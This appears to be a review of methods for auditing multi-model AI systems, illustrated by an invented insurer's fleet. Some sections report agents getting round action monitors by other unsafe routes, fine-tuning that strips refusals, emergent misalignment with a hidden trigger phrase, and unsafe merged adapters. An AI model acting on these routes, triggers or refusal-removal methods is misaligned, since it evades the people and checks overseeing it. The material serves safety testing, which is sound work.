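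Contracts are most useful where ordinary code can check a guarantee on every output. A few lines of code between the reader and the checker could reject any date that isn't in year-month-day form. That part of the contract would then hold whatever the reader did, and the insurer would have noticed the April update on its first invoice. The code couldn't check whether the reader had copied the right date from the page.

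The calculation also depends on measuring each model's failure rate on the inputs it will actually receive. Improving one model can change the inputs to another and make the system worse. Suppose the coverage checker errs on 1 in 50 claims from small foreign clinics, which tend to send handwritten invoices, and on 1 in 2,000 of all other claims. The old reader couldn't read most handwriting, so it sent those invoices to a person, and only 2% of the claims that reached the checker came from such clinics. The checker's overall failure rate was 0.89 in 1,000. The new reader handles handwriting well, so the share rises to 20%. This raises the checker's failure rate to 4.4 in 1,000, although the checker is unchanged and the reader still meets its contract.

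Some developers put a monitor between an agent and its tools to block unsafe actions one at a time. Dantas and colleagues call this the most mature form of enforcement and cite a study of household agents in which it reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%. But they report a single study of agents that carried out customer transactions, where blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. The agents had found other unsafe routes to their goals, though part of the shortfall may reflect tasks they would have failed anyway. Dantas and colleagues give the lowest grade of certainty to the evidence for seven of their nine main claims.

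### Two harmless capabilities and a forbidden one

A system can also do something forbidden even when every component honours its contract. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this using only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden. The only rule is that anyone with both u₁ and u₂ can do f. An agent with only u₁ cannot do f, and neither can an agent with only u₂, but the two agents together can.

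At the insurer, u₁ might let the system change a customer's bank details when the customer writes in, and u₂ might let it pay small claims without human approval. Each is reasonable on its own. With both, the system can send money to an account nobody has checked, so a fraudster could get paid by sending a convincing letter and a small claim.

The result depends on some capabilities requiring two earlier ones together. If every new capability came from a single earlier one, the combined agents could reach nothing that one of them couldn't already reach alone, and checking each agent separately would be enough. Spera calls his counterexample "intentionally minimal" and acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have known about the underlying effect for decades. He presents the formal treatment for AI agents as his contribution.

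He goes too far in saying that better component design cannot fix the problem. The insurer could restrict its payment model to paying into accounts that a person has confirmed. The two original permissions would then no longer be enough to produce the forbidden result. The theorem does show that an auditor who examines each model alone can miss the danger, because the need for the restriction is apparent only when someone considers the two permissions together.

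Spera's algorithm searches for such combinations by computing a closure, the full set of capabilities that can follow from a starting set. It counts the missing prerequisites for each rule. Whenever a capability becomes available, the algorithm lowers the count for every rule that needs it. When a rule's count reaches zero, the algorithm adds that rule's result to the set, and it continues until it can add no new capabilities.

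Suppose the insurer's models can read customers' emails, edit customer records and pay small claims. There are two rules:

1. Reading emails and editing records together allow changes to bank details on request.
2. Changing bank details on request and paying small claims together allow payment into an unchecked account.

Both counters start at two. Reading emails lowers the first counter to one, and editing records lowers it to zero, which adds the ability to change bank details. That ability and paying small claims each lower the second counter by one, so it also reaches zero and the algorithm reports the forbidden payment. Any two of the three original capabilities would have been safe together, so testing every pair of models would not have revealed the problem.

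The algorithm runs quickly because it processes each capability and each prerequisite only once. If a new model added a rule, the insurer could rerun the whole check in well under a second. Finding the rules is slower, and the algorithm needs a complete list of them because one missing rule can produce a false all-clear. Spera's abstract gives a formula for how many activity logs it would take to learn the rules, but Spera describes that question as open later in the paper. The method also checks only what a system is able to do, so it would not have found the date error, in which every model used a capability it was supposed to have.

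Spera examined 900 logs of AI agents using several tools, taken from two public collections, to see how common joint dependencies are. In 383 of them (42.6%), at least one step had several joint prerequisites. Most of these dependencies may be harmless. For example, the insurer's letter writer needs both a coverage decision and an amount, and that combination poses no danger. An automated rule identified the dependencies, and two people checked a tenth of the logs in one collection and agreed well with each other. Spera had not yet repeated the study on two further collections that come with independent labels.

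A side result may matter more for testing. Spera counted how often different planning programs started a step before all its prerequisites were ready. A planner that tracked dependencies only in pairs never started a step early in synthetic runs, where parallel branches advanced at the same pace. On real logs with delays between branches, it started early in 21.4% of the cases with joint dependencies. At the insurer, this would be like the letter writer drafting a reply before the fraud score arrives. A test that supplies all the stored inputs at once would never reveal the problem.

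Two of the paper's other theorems don't hold as stated. One is that capabilities have diminishing returns, meaning that adding a capability to a larger set never gains more than adding it to a smaller set. The counterexample above contradicts this, because adding u₂ to an empty set gains one capability, while adding it to u₁ gains two (u₂ and f).

The other theorem concerns the smallest dangerous combinations, which become safe if any one member is removed. Spera claims that recognising one is coNP-complete, which would mean that computer scientists know no fast general method for doing it. But his own algorithm can do it quickly, by running once on the full set and once with each member removed. Listing every such combination can take a long time. If a forbidden result needed ten ingredients, and a different four of the insurer's 40 models could supply each one, there would be 4^10, or 1,048,576,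 smallest dangerous combinations.

These errors do not affect the counterexample or the closure algorithm. Spera works for Minerva CQ, which has a provisional patent on the methods, and he has written a companion paper on applying them to customer-service AI.

### Whether the cost of checking grows exponentially

A long chain of models might be harder to check than a short one even if each model is simple. Wang claims that the number of tests grows exponentially with the length of the chain, and that ten reasoning steps can take 1,024 times as much work to verify as one. If he were right, end-to-end testing would quickly become impractical as chains got longer.

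The claim concerns calibration, which takes more tests to measure when L, the limit on how sharply the calibration gap can change, is larger. For a chain of K models, Wang proves that

L(system) ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K + 1

and that the number of tests must be at least proportional to L(system) × ε/δ³, where ε is the error rate and δ the required precision. If every model has the same L, he concludes, the number of tests grows at least as fast as L^K.

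The first formula doesn't establish a minimum number of tests, because it gives a maximum for the system's L and that would require a minimum. Suppose each of two models passes on a score between 0 and 1, and neither can more than double a difference in the score it receives. Together they could multiply a difference by four. But if the first model only sends scores above 0.9, and the second model's output varies only for scores below 0.5, changes to the original input don't affect the final score. Only chains that come close to the maximum must require exponentially many tests. An auditor who knows nothing else about a chain may still have to plan for that case to get a guarantee about its calibration.

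The number of tests the insurer's system needs depends heavily on what the auditor measures. If a five-model route had a 5% error rate and actually reached L = 2^5 = 32, measuring its calibration error to within one percentage point would take about 1.6 million random tests, ignoring constant factors. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would take only 2,995 tests with no failures, even for fifty models, because each claim is either right or wrong. Choosing test cases by confidence level would keep L from increasing the number of calibration tests, since Wang's formula for that method doesn't contain L.

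The experiments don't settle whether growth is exponential. In synthetic chains of one to five models, Wang found that the number of tests grew by a factor of about 1.73 with each added model. He also tested one real chain of two models and estimated its L at 3.05, compared with 1.41 for a single model. A straight line fits those two values as well as an exponential curve does.

Wang adds that components such as document search and tool use can change their output abruptly, which makes their L infinite and end-to-end verification "infeasible at any sample size". This argument has the same gap, because an infinite maximum is consistent with any actual L for the system. Abrupt changes also don't prevent the failure rate from being measured. The insurer can still count how many claims come out right, even if its system looks up a policy in a database halfway through a claim.

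### Failures among interacting agents

The formal results leave open which failures an auditor should look for. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, offer a list for organisations that control all the agents they run. They wrote it at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, with support from the Australian government. Their starting point is that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They name six failure modes, shown here with invented examples from the insurer:

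| Failure mode | What happens | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent's errors spread and grow as others build on them | The coverage checker, fraud scorer and letter writer all use the same misread date |
| Inter-agent communication failures | Agents misinterpret messages, lose information or get stuck in a loop | Two agents keep returning an incomplete claim to each other |
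| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs | Ten adapters on one base model all misread invoices from the same hospital |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's errors when they should check independently | The fraud scorer treats a valid claim as suspicious because the checker has rejected it |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent acts on wrong assumptions about what other agents know or will do | The letter writer omits the reason for a refusal because it expects another agent to send it |
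| Mixed motive dynamics | Each agent does well by its own measure, but the overall result is worse | The fraud scorer catches more fraud by flagging so many claims that handlers stop reading the flags |

Tests of single models can reveal some of these failures. The auditor could look for conformity bias by running the fraud scorer twice on the same claims, once with the correct coverage decision and once with a wrong one, and counting how often its verdict changes. The auditor could look for monoculture collapse by giving several models the same difficult invoices and comparing their errors. Suppose the insurer used a second document reader to check the first, and each failed on 1 invoice in 1,000. If the second repeated half of the first's errors, both would fail on 1 invoice in 2,000, compared with 1 in a million if their errors were independent.

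Loops and conflicting incentives are much harder to find this way because they depend on how the agents respond to each other over time. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with simulations and increasing real-world exposure in stages, combined with data from live operation, comparisons with a suitable baseline, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. Their list of six problems helps an auditor decide where to look, but it doesn't rank them by harm because the harm depends on what an organisation uses its agents for.

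### Abilities that no single model has

Combining models can also produce abilities that none of them has alone. That is usually why people combine them, but it means that tests of each model for dangerous abilities may miss what the system can do. In their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, Tomašev and colleagues argue that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear across a network of narrower agents that hand tasks to one another. Most safety research is based on the assumption that AGI will arrive as a single system, which its developer could test before release.

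In that case, the change might go unnoticed at first. It could be gradual, as agents with new skills join the network, or sudden, if someone introduces a coordinator that is better at matching tasks to agents. After a sudden change, the specialists would be the same models as the day before and would pass the same tests. Tomašev and colleagues also allow for networks with no central coordinator, and for networks in which the agents set the objectives and hire people to do narrow tasks.

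They suggest watching the whole network for signs of this. An observer could track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether some agents settle into stable groups that exchange a lot of information. The insurer could do something similar on a small scale by testing its coordinator on tasks that no single specialist can perform and repeating the tests whenever the coordinator changes.

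Tomašev and colleagues say that their framework concerns large future networks, not today's systems. Whether general intelligence will emerge from such networks is speculative, and their financial-report example shows only that agents can combine different skills on a task someone has planned for them. They propose several layers of protection: rules for how agents trade with one another, safeguards on each agent, monitoring, and regulation. They expect the layers to work well together if their failures are largely unrelated. But they note that many agents may be copies of one base model, which would make coordination easier. Shared base models also create the risk that Reid and colleagues call monoculture collapse, because an input that gets past one copy's safeguards may get past them all, including those of any copy the organisation uses as a monitor.

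## Experiments on what breaks when one model is replaced

The insurer's new document reader was better at reading documents than the old one, but it still led the system to refuse a valid claim. In experiments, researchers have replaced one component, kept the rest fixed and measured what changed. Most of these experiments involve only one or two models at a time, so applying their results to a fleet of 40 requires some care.

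### When a better model makes the system worse

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, gave this problem a name and a definition. Suppose an upstream model passes its output to a downstream model. An update to the upstream model is a self-defeating improvement if it improves that model's own test result but worsens the result of a downstream model, even after engineers retrain the downstream model on the new output. If v is the upstream model, w the downstream one, ℓ the test error of each, and a prime marks the version after the update, then

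ℓ_v(v′) ≤ ℓ_v(v) but ℓ_w(w′) > ℓ_w(w)

The insurer's date error probably wouldn't count as a self-defeating improvement, because the term covers only problems that retraining doesn't fix, and the coverage checker could have learned to read the new dates with retraining.

Wu and colleagues divide the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts, any of which can grow when the upstream model improves. The first, upstream error, would remain even if the downstream model made the best possible use of its input. For example, a model that separates cats from dogs might improve by representing all dogs alike. A second model that uses those representations to identify breeds would then lose the details it needs.

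Downstream approximation error occurs when the downstream model is too simple to use the better input. Suppose fraudulent claims arrive either on the day of treatment or more than 300 days later, and the old document reader wrongly recorded same-day claims as a year late. A fraud scorer that can apply only one cutoff would catch both groups by flagging everything over 300 days. Once a new reader records the delays correctly, no single cutoff separates the fraudulent claims from the honest ones, whose delays fall in between.

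A more flexible scorer could learn two cutoffs, but it might place one of them badly if it had only six past claims to learn from. Error caused by limited data or imperfect training is called downstream estimation error.

A fourth kind, compatibility error, is a part of upstream error that appears when a downstream model depends on two upstream models. Suppose two document readers process every invoice. One is right 95% of the time and the other 90%, and they never make errors on the same invoice. If a person checks every disagreement, no error gets through. The insurer then updates the weaker reader, and the new version gives the same answers as the stronger one. Its accuracy rises to 95%, but the readers never disagree, so 5% of invoices go through with an error.

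To see whether this happens in practice, Wu and colleagues built a system that detects cars and pedestrians from pairs of photographs taken side by side. Its first model estimates disparity, how far each object shifts between the left and right images. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones, and depth equals a constant divided by disparity. A simple program turns the depths into a cloud of points in space, and separate models search that cloud for cars and pedestrians.

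The researchers trained the first model twice, once to minimise errors in depth and once to minimise errors in disparity. The second version did better on the chosen test, with an average disparity error of 1.21 compared with 1.28 for the first. They then trained two types of detector on the output of each version. The table shows the detectors' average precision in three-dimensional detection, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms.

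| Detector | Old disparity model | New disparity model | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN, cars | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Frustum PointNet, cars | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Point-RCNN, pedestrians | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Frustum PointNet, pedestrians | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

All four scores for detection from a bird's-eye view also fell, so seven of the eight scores got worse. The last column shows that better disparities can help a great deal, but this update made the model more accurate for nearby objects and less accurate for distant ones, and most cars in the photographs were far away.

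The pedestrian result needs another explanation, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new model was better. The detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes had probably become noisier. When the researchers removed distant pedestrians from the training data, the new disparity model led to higher scores than the old one in all four pedestrian comparisons. But Point-RCNN's score in three dimensions was 34.20, still slightly below the original system's 34.42.

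This experiment shows that self-defeating improvements can occur in a realistic system, but it can't show how common they are in large fleets because it covers only one upstream update and one set of road photographs. The drops of about one point for cars may partly reflect chance differences between training runs. Wu and colleagues note that an upstream model in a large system may have hundreds or thousands of models that depend on it, so retraining and testing all of them after every update could take a lot of work.

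### Old successes that become failures

A single model can also improve on average while failing at things it used to get right. Suppose the insurer tests two versions of its coverage checker on the same 1,000 claims. The old version is right on 950 and the new one on 960, so accuracy rises from 95% to 96%. A comparison claim by claim might look like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
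|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 920 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 10 |

The 30 claims in the top right are negative flips, which are claims that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. The new version makes only 40 errors, but three-quarters of them are negative flips. The two accuracy figures alone would allow any number of negative flips from 0 to 40. If the checker handles 11,250 claims a month, a flip rate of 3% means the new version gets about 340 claims wrong each month that the old version would have handled correctly.

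Researchers calculate the flip rate in two ways. Dividing by all cases gives 30/1,000, or 3%, while dividing by the cases the old version got right gives 30/950, or about 3.2%. The difference is small here but large when the old version was often wrong.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, examined negative flips in specialists that share a base model. When an organisation replaces the base, it has to retrain every adapter built on it. The researchers did this for several base updates, including Llama 1 to Llama 2, and kept the training procedure for each task the same. They found negative flips in tasks including mathematics, common-sense questions and conversation summaries.

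They also argued that a change from one wrong answer to another can matter, because people learn to work around familiar mistakes. The insurer's staff may know that the old coverage checker marks every dental claim as "unclear", and have a rule that sends those claims to a person. If the new version marks some of them "not covered" instead, accuracy stays the same, but the rule no longer sends those claims to a person.

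The proposed remedy is a compatibility adapter, which starts as a copy of the new adapter and is trained further. The training pulls it towards the new model's predictions wherever it already predicts the right next piece of text, and towards the old model's predictions elsewhere. This reduced negative flips by up to 40%, so at least 60% of them remained. The models are now old, and the study didn't measure what happens when several retrained specialists work together.

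*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that negative flips in classifiers are most likely when an update adds classes, because this leaves less room between neighbouring classes. The insurer's medical-code extractor would face this risk whenever it had to learn new diagnosis codes.

### Measurements on current models

An update can affect the grader as well as the models it grades. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested language models that rate, from 0 to 3, how well a passage answers a search query. It compared their ratings with human ratings across successive versions of six model families, including Gemini Flash up to version 3.8, using the same instructions throughout.

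The newer version was often no better, and the effect of an update could depend on the prompt. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with the human ratings from 55.8% to 35.6% on one set of queries when the prompt asked for a rating directly. The same replacement raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1% when the prompt had the model work through a list of questions first. If the insurer used such a model to grade its letters, an update could change the letter writer's score even though the letter writer hadn't changed.

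Under the direct prompt, GPT-5 Mini must have lost more than the 28.0% of its predecessor's correct ratings that Yu and colleagues report. Agreement fell by 20 to 22 percentage points on the two sets of queries, so at least 20% of all ratings must have changed from right to wrong, but 28% of the previously correct ratings would be only about 16% of the total. The 28.0% figure makes sense as a share of all ratings, which would mean that the new model lost nearly half of the old one's correct ratings. On the same basis, replacing Gemini 3.7 Flash with 3.8 Flash changed 2.3% of all ratings from right to wrong, or about 5% of those that had been correct.

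For the Gemini Flash models, the researchers also asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to explain why a newer version had gone wrong. With the list of questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash attributed 18.3% of the failures to a final score that contradicted the newer version's own sound reasoning. People checked only 50 of these explanations, so the breakdown is tentative. An auditor could still test for such contradictions without knowing the right rating.

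Another experiment changed the retriever, the component that finds passages for a language model to read. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced BM25, a traditional word-matching retriever, with each of three neural retrievers, using three collections of questions and lists of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 passages. In all 45 comparisons, the neural retriever found a relevant passage for more questions than BM25 did, but found none for some questions where BM25 had succeeded.

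Replacing BM25 with a retriever called E5 gave one of the better results. On a set of 3,452 questions, with ten passages retrieved for each, the number of questions with a relevant passage rose from 1,600 to 2,959. E5 gained 1,422 questions and lost 63, which is 3.9% of BM25's successes. Losses were greater when only the top passage counted, ranging from 8.6% to 37.5% across the three retrievers and three collections. For questions that require facts from more than one passage, the loss at ten passages was about 2% if success meant finding any relevant passage, but 12% to 17% if it meant finding all of them.

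Combining the rankings of both retrievers prevented many of these losses. In the E5 example, one method cut the lost questions from 63 to 12 but also reduced the net gain from 1,359 questions to 997. The insurer might accept that trade if its staff relied on the old retriever's successes, though it would have to keep both retrievers running.

Irankhah and Arif then tested a small composite system by giving the passages to a language model that they left unchanged. When a new retriever had lost the relevant passage, the model's answer went from right to wrong for 15% to 21% of questions, compared with 1% to 7% in control groups. The 15% to 21% range is low mainly because the model had already answered most of these questions wrongly with BM25's passages. Of the 79 it had answered correctly, it now got 76 wrong. Damage from an upstream update can therefore go unnoticed when the downstream model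 is weak, and might appear only when someone improves that model. The test used only one language model and one collection of questions.

### Real change or chance

Language models often give different answers to the same question, so some apparent negative flips are just chance. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each model 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. He compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, using small compressed versions of each. To decide which questions had really changed, he borrowed a measure from clinical psychology that divides the change in a patient's score by the amount of change that measurement error would normally cause:

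RCI = (p₂ − p₁) / S

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers before and after the update, and S is the standard error of their difference. A result above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration.

Qwen's accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, but it became reliably worse on 12.7% of questions and better on 15.3%. Llama's accuracy rose by 1.6 points, with 10.3% of questions worse and 11.0% better, although another passage in the paper gives higher counts for both. Comparing a single run of each version would have misidentified many of these changes. Of the 329 Llama questions whose result changed between single runs, 83 showed no reliable change over ten runs. Comparing single runs also missed 179 of the 425 questions that did change reliably.

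The measure probably counts some chance differences as real. It uses the same S for every question in a comparison, and for Llama a difference of two right answers out of ten counts as reliable. If both versions had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their scores would differ by at least two about half the time. Cacioli reports finding more change after adjusting S for difficulty. Chance cannot explain most of the Qwen result, because scores on half of the questions that changed moved by at least nine out of ten.

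The changes varied by subject. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, economics and psychology, while Qwen 3 got worse at law and better at the other three. Which questions changed for one family was almost unrelated to which changed for the other, so an auditor who studied one supplier's update would have learned little about which cases another's might break.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) looked for signals in the models' behaviour that could identify the likely flips in five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The signals included how confident the new model was, how much its predictions differed from the old model's, and how far its internal representation of the same text had moved. In one flip, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth and the new one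 chose the howler monkey.

The new model's confidence was the most useful signal on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics, while comparing the two models' predictions more often helped on harder mathematics and programming. On one multiple-choice test, a ranking by confidence rated a random negative flip as riskier than a random preserved answer 82% to 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This calculation covered only questions the old model had answered correctly, and in live use nobody may know which those are. With all questions included, the figure dropped to between 59% and 63%.

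They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This can repair negative flips, but it also loses correct answers that only the new model would have found. Only one of the three cases they discuss in detail showed a clear gain, of 1.8 points on a set of 164 programming problems, or about three problems. They had also chosen the signal after seeing the results. For a fleet of 40, the insurer would probably need to find a separate signal for each kind of task and check it again after each update. It would also have to keep the old models in service.

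### Side effects of fine-tuning

The studies above measured how well the models did their intended tasks. Fine-tuning a specialist can also change behaviour unrelated to its task, and the specialist's own tests are unlikely to reveal this.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early example in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They further fine-tuned chat models that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples was enough to remove most of its refusals. Fine-tuning on ordinary collections of harmless instructions also made the models comply with harmful requests more often, though the effect was smaller. The insurer's letter writer could lose some of its safety training in the same way, even if every letter in its training data were harmless.

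Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans, an effect they called emergent misalignment. On a set of selected questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time. Models trained on secure code did not do this, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a security class. So the effect depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions as well as on the code.

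In another version of the experiment, the model wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase, and it was broadly misaligned only when the phrase was present. An auditor who didn't know the phrase could run thousands of tests without seeing the problem.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect with other harmful data, such as bad medical advice, and in models with as few as half a billion weights. They also produced it with a very small adapter. An update to one specialist in a fleet can therefore look negligible in size and still change how that specialist behaves in general.

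These experiments show that an auditor can't assume that safety results for a base model still apply to the specialists built on it. Each adapter, and each new version of it, needs some tests outside its own task. The experiments used deliberately harmful training data, so they don't show that a typical insurance specialist would become misaligned. A closer match to the experiments would be a specialist that writes letters and was trained on old ones in which staff had misled customers.

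### Combining adapters

An organisation can also add two adapters to the same base model at once, to give it both skills. If W stands for the base weights and A and B for the changes that each adapter makes, the combined model has weights

W + A + B

Tests of W + A and W + B don't cover the model with both adapters. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever an internal score is above zero, and the base model gives a certain harmful request a score of 3. Each adapter lowers the score by 2. With either adapter alone, the score is 1 and the model refuses, but with both it is −1 and the model complies. In real models, the effects of two adapters may not add up so neatly.

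*Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) found that common ways of merging models can pass on unsafe behaviour along with useful skills. Some of the models were already unsafe before merging, so the results don't show how often merging two acceptable models would produce an unsafe one. If the insurer had ten adapters for one base model, it could combine two or more of them in 1,013 ways. Loading only one adapter at a time avoids the problems of merging, but the specialists can still interact through the messages they exchange.

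### Finding the component at fault

*SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) presents a method for finding which component caused a composite system to fail after an update, and tries it on a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. The system has six neural networks. The first detects objects such as signals and road crossings, and passes some kinds of object to one of five classifiers, such as one that reads the speed limit on a sign.

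The method compares two runs of the system, one on an original image and one on an altered copy, such as one with added fog or blur. The tester writes rules about how the outputs should relate, so nobody needs to know the right answer for either image. For example, fog may hide some objects, but it shouldn't make the detector find new ones, and a classifier should give the same label in both runs. The software records which components ran, along with their inputs and outputs, and marks the run as a failure if any component breaks its rules.

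It then calculates the share of failed runs in which each component broke its rules. If the detector broke its rules in 80 of 100 failed runs and the speed-sign classifier in 40, their scores would be 0.8 and 0.4. Dividing each score by their sum, 1.2, gives the detector two-thirds of the blame and the classifier one-third.

In the experiment, fog caused particular trouble for the detector and less for the classifiers. But only two of the five classifiers ran, and the other three kept a score of zero because none of the images required them. In a fleet with many rarely used specialists, someone reading the scores could easily mistake untested specialists for reliable ones.

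Chowdhury and D'Souza also checked the method on three image classifiers whose accuracy they could measure directly. Its estimates were within 2 percentage points of the true accuracy. By their own figures, the method misidentified the weakest classifier, although they say it was correct. The one it picked had a true accuracy of 80.00%, while another had 79.84%. The gap is only 0.16 points, so the result mostly shows that the method can't separate components of nearly equal quality.

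A more serious problem is that blame can fall on the wrong component. The published procedure adds a mark against any component that runs for one image but not for the other. If fog causes the detector to miss a speed sign, the speed-sign classifier never runs and receives a mark for the detector's mistake. The researchers acknowledge that their scores show which components tend to deviate when the system fails, not which ones cause the failure.

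They altered images, not models, but the insurer could adapt the method to updates by running the same claim through the old and new configurations. For the broken wrist claim, the outputs of the document reader, coverage checker, fraud scorer and letter writer would all differ. If the rules treated every difference as a fault, each model would receive a quarter of the blame. If the rules accepted any correct date notation, the document reader would receive no blame, and the coverage checker would look like the source of the problem.

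Chowdhury and D'Souza suggest that future versions could change components deliberately to find causes. The insurer could put the old document reader back, keep everything else the same and run the claim again. The claim would then go through, showing that the new reader had triggered the refusal. But the claim would also go through if the insurer kept the new reader and taught the coverage checker to read dates day first, so the test would not show which team should fix the problem.

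## Experiments with regression tests and release checks

Putting the old document reader back would show the insurer what had triggered the refusal, but by then the policyholder would already have the letter. The insurer can look for such failures before release with a regression test, which runs the same cases before and after a change. This is simple for ordinary software, which nearly always gives the same output for the same input. A language model's output can vary, so one new failure may be chance, and the insurer has to decide how much evidence it needs before it blocks an update.

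### From a new version to a release

An organisation that receives a new version of one component can take eight steps:

1. Record the current configuration.
2. Find the components that depend on the changed one.
3. Select the tests.
4. Run the old and new versions on the same cases.
5. Compare the results by risk category.
6. Decide whether to release the update, block it or investigate.
7. Release it to a small share of live traffic.
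8. Keep a way back to the old version.

Suppose the supplier of the insurer's medical-code extractor moves it to a newer base model. The insurer first lists the versions of all 40 models and the router. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, adds prompts, search pipelines and the documents they search to this list, because changing any of them can alter behaviour even when the application's own code does not change. The insurer then tests on a frozen copy of this configuration, since another model in the live system will probably change within a day.

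The coverage checker, the fraud scorer and the letter writer all use the extractor's codes, so the insurer has to include them in the test, but this doesn't help it choose which claims to test. In ordinary software, engineers can often trace a changed line of code to the tests that run it. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out that when they change an agent built on a language model, they can't identify the affected test questions in this way. A new base model could change how the extractor handles any diagnosis.

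*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends testing each update on a permanent set of cases, to check whether the system still gets right what it used to, and on a fresh set that reflects changes in the requests. The insurer selects 2,000 claims with known codes from both sets and sorts them by the harm a wrong code could do. One category is fractures in patients over 60. If the extractor wrongly attributes such a fracture to osteoporosis, the coverage checker may refuse the claim because the illness predates the trip.

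The insurer runs both versions on all 2,000 claims. In the table, "fixed" counts claims that only the new version codes correctly, and "broken" counts negative flips.

| Category | Claims | Old version right | Fixed | Broken | New version right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illnesses | 900 | 860 | 22 | 6 | 876 |
| Fractures, patients over 60 | 200 | 190 | 1 | 13 | 178 |
| Other injuries | 600 | 576 | 10 | 4 | 582 |
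| Dental treatment | 300 | 274 | 21 | 5 | 290 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,900 | 54 | 28 | 1,926 |

The update raises overall accuracy from 95.0% to 96.3% but lowers accuracy on fractures in older patients from 95% to 89%. A release gate that checked only overall accuracy would let it through. *CASPER* (2026), which presents a method for choosing regression tests, builds on an argument that testers should track groups of related cases, because a single failure gives too little information and too much is hidden in an overall score. The insurer should choose its groups before it sees the results, because someone who tries enough groupings afterwards will find one that got worse by chance.

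The insurer also sends the claims through their complete routes to check whether the wrong codes lead to wrong refusals. If they do, the insurer can block the update, or release the new extractor but keep the old one for fractures in older patients. The second option preserves most of the improvement, but the insurer then has to maintain two extractors and test a new routing rule.

Releasing a new version to a small share of traffic is a weak check for rare faults. The extractor handles about 375 claims a day, so a 5% share would give the new version about 56 claims in three days. A fault that affected 1 claim in 20 would have a 94% chance of appearing at least once, but a fault that affected 1 in 1,000 would have only a 5% chance. Someone would also have to notice the fault when it appeared. This step is mainly useful for finding crashes and large errors that the test environment didn't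 reproduce.

To be able to switch back, the insurer needs to keep the old extractor ready to run and keep a list of the claims the new one has handled. Switching back protects later policyholders but doesn't correct letters the insurer has already sent.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose the old extractor is right 95% of the time, and the insurer wants to know if the new one has fallen to 93%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when accuracy hasn't changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. Statisticians call the second figure the test's power. If the insurer tests each version on a separate random sample, the number of cases for each is

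n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07) / 0.02² ≈ 1,740

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% figures. The second bracket measures how much chance affects the two accuracy figures, and 0.02 is the fall in accuracy to be detected. Because that fall is squared, detecting a one-point fall would take roughly four times as many cases.

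Running both versions on the same claims usually takes fewer claims than testing them on separate sets, because a difficult claim is then difficult for both. McNemar's test, the standard method for this comparison, uses only the claims that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the update did not change accuracy, each of these claims would be as likely to be a fix as a break. For fractures in older patients, the insurer found 13 breaks and 1 fix. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, the chance of at least 13 breaks among 14 such claims would be 15/16,384, or less than 1 in 1,000. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 8 fixes and 1 break among 20 cases. The test excludes the other 11, where both methods were right or both were wrong.

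The saving depends on ψ (psi), the share of cases that only one version gets right:

n ≈ (1.645√ψ + 0.842√(ψ − 0.02²))² / 0.02²

If the new extractor breaks 3% of claims and fixes 1%, ψ is 4% and the insurer needs about 620 claims. If it breaks 5% and fixes 3%, accuracy falls by the same two points, but the insurer needs about 1,235 claims. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, ψ would be about 11% and pairing would not reduce the number of claims needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared the paired and unpaired formulas on 40 pairs of language models. For every pair, the unpaired formula required more cases, between 1.33 and 5.39 times as many, with a median of 2.15.

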